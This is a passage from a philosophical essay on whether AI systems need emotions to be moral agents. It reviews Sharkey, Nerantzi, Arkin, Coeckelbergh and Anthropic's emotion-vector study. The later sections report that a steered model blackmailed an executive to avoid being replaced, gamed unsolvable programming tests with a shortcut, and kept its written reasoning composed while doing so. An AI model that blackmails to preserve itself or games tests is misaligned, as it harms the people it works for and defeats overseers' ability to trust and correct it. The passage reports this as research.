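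Semler's best answer is that wrongness differs from colour because people give reasons why an act deserves anger, and others can assess those reasons, while nobody gives reasons why a wall ought to look red. A machine that could follow the argument that patients need the truth to plan their lives might have corrected the doctors instead of copying them.

### Sharkey: emotion and the living body

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, argues that robots cannot be moral agents because they are not alive. In *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, Danaher (2019) thinks her emphasis on biology is misleading and her argument is really about emotion.

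1. A moral agent needs emotions, especially those that people have towards one another, such as empathy, shame and resentment.
2. Only a biological being can have emotions.
3. Robots are not biological beings.
4. So robots cannot be moral agents.

Sharkey draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the brain chemistry that makes mammals care for their young. This may explain how people came to care about one another, but it does not rule out other ways of coming to care. Pereira and Lopes (2020), in *Cognition with or Without Emotions?*, reject a similar claim, that machines can never have emotional motives because they have no hormones. In their view, emotions serve to prepare an animal for what may happen next, and a machine could do the same by working out possible events in advance and preparing a response to each. They think computers could contain something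 that serves the same function in a decision as fear or sadness, though they do not expect computers to be afraid or sad.

Whether such a substitute would be enough depends on why a moral agent needs emotions. If empathy matters because it leads a nurse to sit with a frightened patient, a substitute with the same effect would be enough, even if it felt nothing. It would not be enough if empathy matters because the patient wants somebody to feel for him.

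A better argument from biology is that an animal can be injured or die, so it has something to fear. Nothing that happens in the hospital is bad for the assistant in this way. However, this suggests that an agent needs something to lose, which a robot that had to maintain itself might also have. The argument is also less convincing about compassion than about fear, because compassion is a response to what somebody else may lose.

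*The heart of an AI* makes the more cautious claim that AI cannot yet make appropriate moral judgements because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy, though a machine might make moral choices without a conscience to motivate it. The point about motivation is stronger than the one about judgement, since language models already produce many judgements that people find appropriate.

### Nerantzi: are AI agents like psychopaths?

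Journalists often compare AI with psychopaths. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) asks what the comparison means and what it implies about blame. She begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination. A language model has also learned about emotions such as grief from other people's words.

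Nerantzi compares what psychologists call subclinical psychopaths with AI agents designed to choose whatever action will best achieve their goal. Subclinical psychopaths are callous and manipulative but not impulsive, and may have successful careers in finance. Neither they nor the AI agents have guilt or compassion to restrain them, and both are good at finding means to an end. Both can also recognise people's emotions and imitate sympathy, which makes people easier to manipulate.

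Nerantzi does not take the comparison between AI and psychopaths literally. Psychopaths are conscious and can feel pain, and she finds insufficient evidence that AI systems are conscious or can feel pain. A psychopath can also reconsider his goals, while an AI agent pursues goals that people have given it. Psychopaths lack guilt even though they are beings of a kind that can normally feel it, whereas she thinks machines lack it because they cannot feel anything.

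The comparison between psychopaths and AI is weakest where Nerantzi describes both as calculating their own interest. A psychopath who cheats a customer wants the money, but an AI agent that does so to increase a company's profits gains nothing, and the danger comes from the goal somebody gave it. Nerantzi also relies on Blair's work on moral and conventional rules, which the later study of prisoners put in doubt.

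She sets out two positions on blame without choosing between them. Some philosophers would excuse psychopaths, on the view that people need emotions to respond to moral reasons. Others follow T. M. Scanlon, who argued that we can blame someone for treating a person's injury as no reason against an act, even if he cannot see why it is one. Criminal courts generally convict psychopaths. The insanity defence covers people who do not understand what they are doing, but not those who understand and do not care.

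Nerantzi argues that anyone who thinks a machine cannot be guilty of a crime because it lacks moral emotions has a reason to excuse psychopaths too. Anyone content to convict psychopaths needs a different reason to excuse machines, such as that they are not conscious or, as Himma argues, that punishment needs a recipient with feelings. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies to a version of this last objection, defending the view that a future military robot could deserve blame for a war crime even if it could not feel pain. It recommends that engineers make such robots respond to criticism. Blame would be useful if criticism changed what the robot did, but the robot would deserve it only if it could recognise that it had done wrong.

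### Arkin: robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks lacking some emotions could be an advantage. Semler reports that Arkin argued in 2010 that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than people because fear and frustration would not impair their decisions. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire on a car that is slow to stop, since he could die if he waits. Commanders could let a robot wait, because they would risk only a machine. Arkin also cited a US Army survey in Iraq, in which soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to report mistreating civilians.

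This is a good reason to keep furious people away from weapons, but it does not show that robots would do better overall, because emotions also stop soldiers from killing. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war allowed Orwell to fire, but he did not, because he saw the man as a fellow creature. A robot that followed the same laws and felt nothing would probably have shot him.

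The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes the opposite view to Arkin. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, he argues that military robots without emotions would lack true moral capacity and be a great moral threat. He calls robots that only follow rules "psychopathic". This objection applies less clearly to a machine that has learned from cases, because it might have learned mercy from stories like Orwell's.

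Arkin also wanted to include some emotion. He and a colleague designed a component that measured "guilt" as a number. If a strike did more harm to civilians than the robot had predicted, the number rose, and above certain levels the robot could no longer use its more destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. Although nobody would say that this robot felt guilty, the number served one function of guilt, which is to stop someone from repeating a harmful act.

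Another argument for emotion is that people need it to make decisions. An essay published by IAI, a British organisation that promotes philosophy, argues that a purely rational robot in an open environment would deliberate endlessly. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient, Elliot, who became emotionally flat after an operation on a brain tumour and could hardly choose a date for an appointment. A time limit would stop a machine from deliberating for ever, but the machine would still need a way to decide which considerations to ignore. Fear narrows people's attention, so a hiker who meets a bear looks for a way out and stops noticing the trees. A machine would need some other way to narrow its attention, and training might provide one.

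### Coeckelbergh: the appearance of emotion

Coeckelbergh thinks that a moral robot needs emotions of some sort, but that it does not have to feel them. He suggests that future robots could learn to create the appearance of having emotions and being fully moral, and that this might be enough for them to take part in moral life. Like Johansson, he points out that people already rely on appearances with one another.

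Critics object that emotional robots would deceive people. Robert and Linda Sparrow wrote in 2006 that people who feel loved or cared for by a robot usually feel that way because they are deluded about what it is. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* separates three complaints in this objection and answers each.

- **The robot intends to deceive.** Coeckelbergh replies that present robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually want only to make communication easier. Nobody minds that children's films show bears that talk and have feelings.
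- **Its emotions are not real.** They are certainly artificial, but he doubts that this matters to somebody who enjoys the exchange. If "real" means that an emotion expresses a true inner self, he points out that some philosophers, including Buddhists, deny that people have one.
- **It pretends to be a kind of being that it is not.** He thinks people may stop caring about this as their values change, and may ask instead whether an emotional response is appropriate to the situation.

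He nevertheless advises today's designers to avoid robots that people would find deceptive, if they want people to trust them.

The comparison with films is a poor one, because nobody relies on a cartoon bear for help. If the assistant writes that it is worried about the father, he may reasonably infer that it will call someone if he gets worse, as a worried nurse would. The message misleads him if the program is no more likely to call than it was before. The appearance of emotion is therefore appropriate only if the machine also behaves accordingly. Coeckelbergh could accept this and still deny that the machine has to feel anything. Véliz would still require feeling, since she thinks the father's distress would not matter to the program even if it called the doctor every time.

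### Anthropic's study of emotion concepts

A language model's emotional words might be unconnected to anything that affects its decisions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines whether this is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had the model write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, then fed the stories back to it and recorded the activity inside the network. From these recordings they extracted a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

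The researchers then checked what the vectors responded to. In a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. To see whether the vectors were reacting only to emotional words, they also used messages that differed only in a number. In one set, a user had taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and wanted advice. As the dose rose towards a lethal amount, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, before the model began its reply.

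These results show only that the vectors accompany certain situations. To test whether they also affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened a vector inside the network without changing the text, a technique called steering. In one experiment, the model chose between two tasks at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. When the researchers strengthened the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model was reading about a task, the model became more likely to choose that task.

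They also steered the model in a fictional office scenario where it could use blackmail. The model, working as an email assistant called Alex, read that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers steered towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to zero when they steered the other way. Anthropic describes the effect of each vector separately, so it is unclear whether these figures come from changing one vector or both at once.

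Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate increase in "anger" made blackmail more common, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that had no honest solution. One task was to add up lists of numbers faster than was possible. The test lists shared a property, and the model wrote a shortcut that relied on it, which passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests had passed. Steering the model towards desperation increased cheating, and steering it towards calm reduced it.

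Anthropic says the model has functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of them, but does not claim that it feels anything. It suggests that these emotions arise because a network has to learn something about how an angry customer or a guilty character behaves in order to predict human writing well. Later training teaches the network to play an assistant, and it may draw on what it learned earlier to fill in the role, as an actor does.

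These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, and the blackmail experiment used a version it never released. Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails anyone. No other group appears to have repeated the steering experiments on blackmail and cheating. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes separate work by Wang and colleagues, who traced the parts of language models that produce emotional language. Their work makes it more plausible that models contain machinery for emotion, but it didn't examine whether that machinery leads models to do wrong.

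### Is it desperation, or only the concept?

Amit Goldenberg and James Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, think that Anthropic has found representations of emotion concepts rather than functional emotions. They argue that an emotion must involve both interpreting a situation flexibly and reorganising how the whole system works in response. They do not object that the model lacks a body or conscious feelings. They think a group of people can have a collective emotion, although no single body contains it.

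They accept that the model interprets situations to some extent, but are suspicious of how consistent the vectors are. Brain-imaging studies have not found a fixed pattern of activity for each human emotion, and the same emotion looks different in different people and at different times. A single pattern for fear therefore looks to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotion. This objection is not very strong, because flexible interpretation only requires that the same event can frighten one person and excite another. A model could do that and still represent fear the same way every time. An emotion may also do the same thing in the model as in the human brain, even if the two store it differently.

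Goldenberg and Gross make a more serious point about reorganisation. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster and her body prepares to run, and this lasts until the danger has passed. They argue that nothing similar happens in the model, which performs the same sequence of calculations for each word whatever state it is in. On their account, the "desperate" vector makes some words more probable, as any other feature of the text does. Anthropic's results partly support this view. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so they may follow a character's feelings while the model writes a story and change when the story ends.

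A language model that performs a fixed sequence of calculations could still have something like narrowed attention. The model gives each earlier word a weight that depends on the network's internal activity. Steering it towards desperation could therefore make it give more weight to a deadline and less to the company's rules, and researchers could measure that change. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a model had emotions if its states produced lasting changes of this kind in several parts of its processing.

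Even then, it would be unclear how much such a model could teach us about people. *How emotions affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, says it is debatable whether the findings tell us anything about emotion in biological brains. But it says they do make a kind of psychiatric monitoring of language models worth trying.

### What such states could do in a moral decision

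Motivation fits Anthropic's results best of the four roles that emotion might play in human morality. Strengthening "desperate" changed what the model did although it had read the same emails. We do not know whether its moral judgement also changed. Researchers could ask the model, under the same steering, whether it is wrong for an assistant to blackmail an executive. If it still said yes, desperation would have worked like a temptation, which leads people to do what they know is wrong. If it said no, desperation would also have changed its judgement, or at least its statement.

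There is less evidence about attention. The "afraid" vector responded to a dangerous dose before the model replied, so it may help direct the model's attention to the danger. Or it may only reflect a danger that the network has already identified. Researchers could test this by weakening the vector and checking whether the model stopped warning people about overdoses.

No steering experiment could show that a functional emotion constitutes a moral judgement, because that depends on what a moral judgement is. Someone who thinks that judging a lie to be wrong means feeling disapproval will say that a pattern of numbers is not a feeling, but someone who thinks it means being disposed to avoid and condemn lies has less reason to object.

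The effect of desperation seems to support Arkin only partly. A state that resembles a human emotion made wrongdoing more common, but Arkin expected robots to be free of fear and anger unless engineers built in those emotions. A model trained on human writing apparently acquires something similar without anyone intending it, so replacing a soldier with such a model would not be enough to give an army a weapon that never panics.

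His opponents can point out that blackmail became more common when the researchers weakened the model's nervousness, which seems to have held it back. Calm, the state that reduced both blackmail and cheating, is also on Anthropic's list of emotions. So these experiments support neither the view that a machine should have no emotions nor the view that any emotion improves it. They better fit Aristotle's view that a good person feels the right emotions to the right degree.

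None of this tests the moral emotions, which Sharkey and Nerantzi care about most, because desperation, calm and nervousness are not moral emotions. A more relevant experiment would weaken the model's vectors for guilt and compassion and see whether it treated people worse. If it did, something in the model would be serving part of the function of a conscience. That result would help to answer those who think a moral agent needs emotions for their effects, but it would not answer Véliz.

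Engineers can measure a machine's state directly while it works, which nobody can do with a frightened soldier. Anthropic suggests treating a rise in "desperate" as a warning that a model may be about to misbehave. It advises against training models to hide such states, because they might learn to conceal other things too. In the programming tasks, weakening "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters along with the cheating. Strengthening "desperate" produced just as much extra cheating, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. This is a problem for Coeckelbergh's suggestion that appearances may be enough, because a nurse who read the assistant's calm messages to the father could not tell what state had influenced them.
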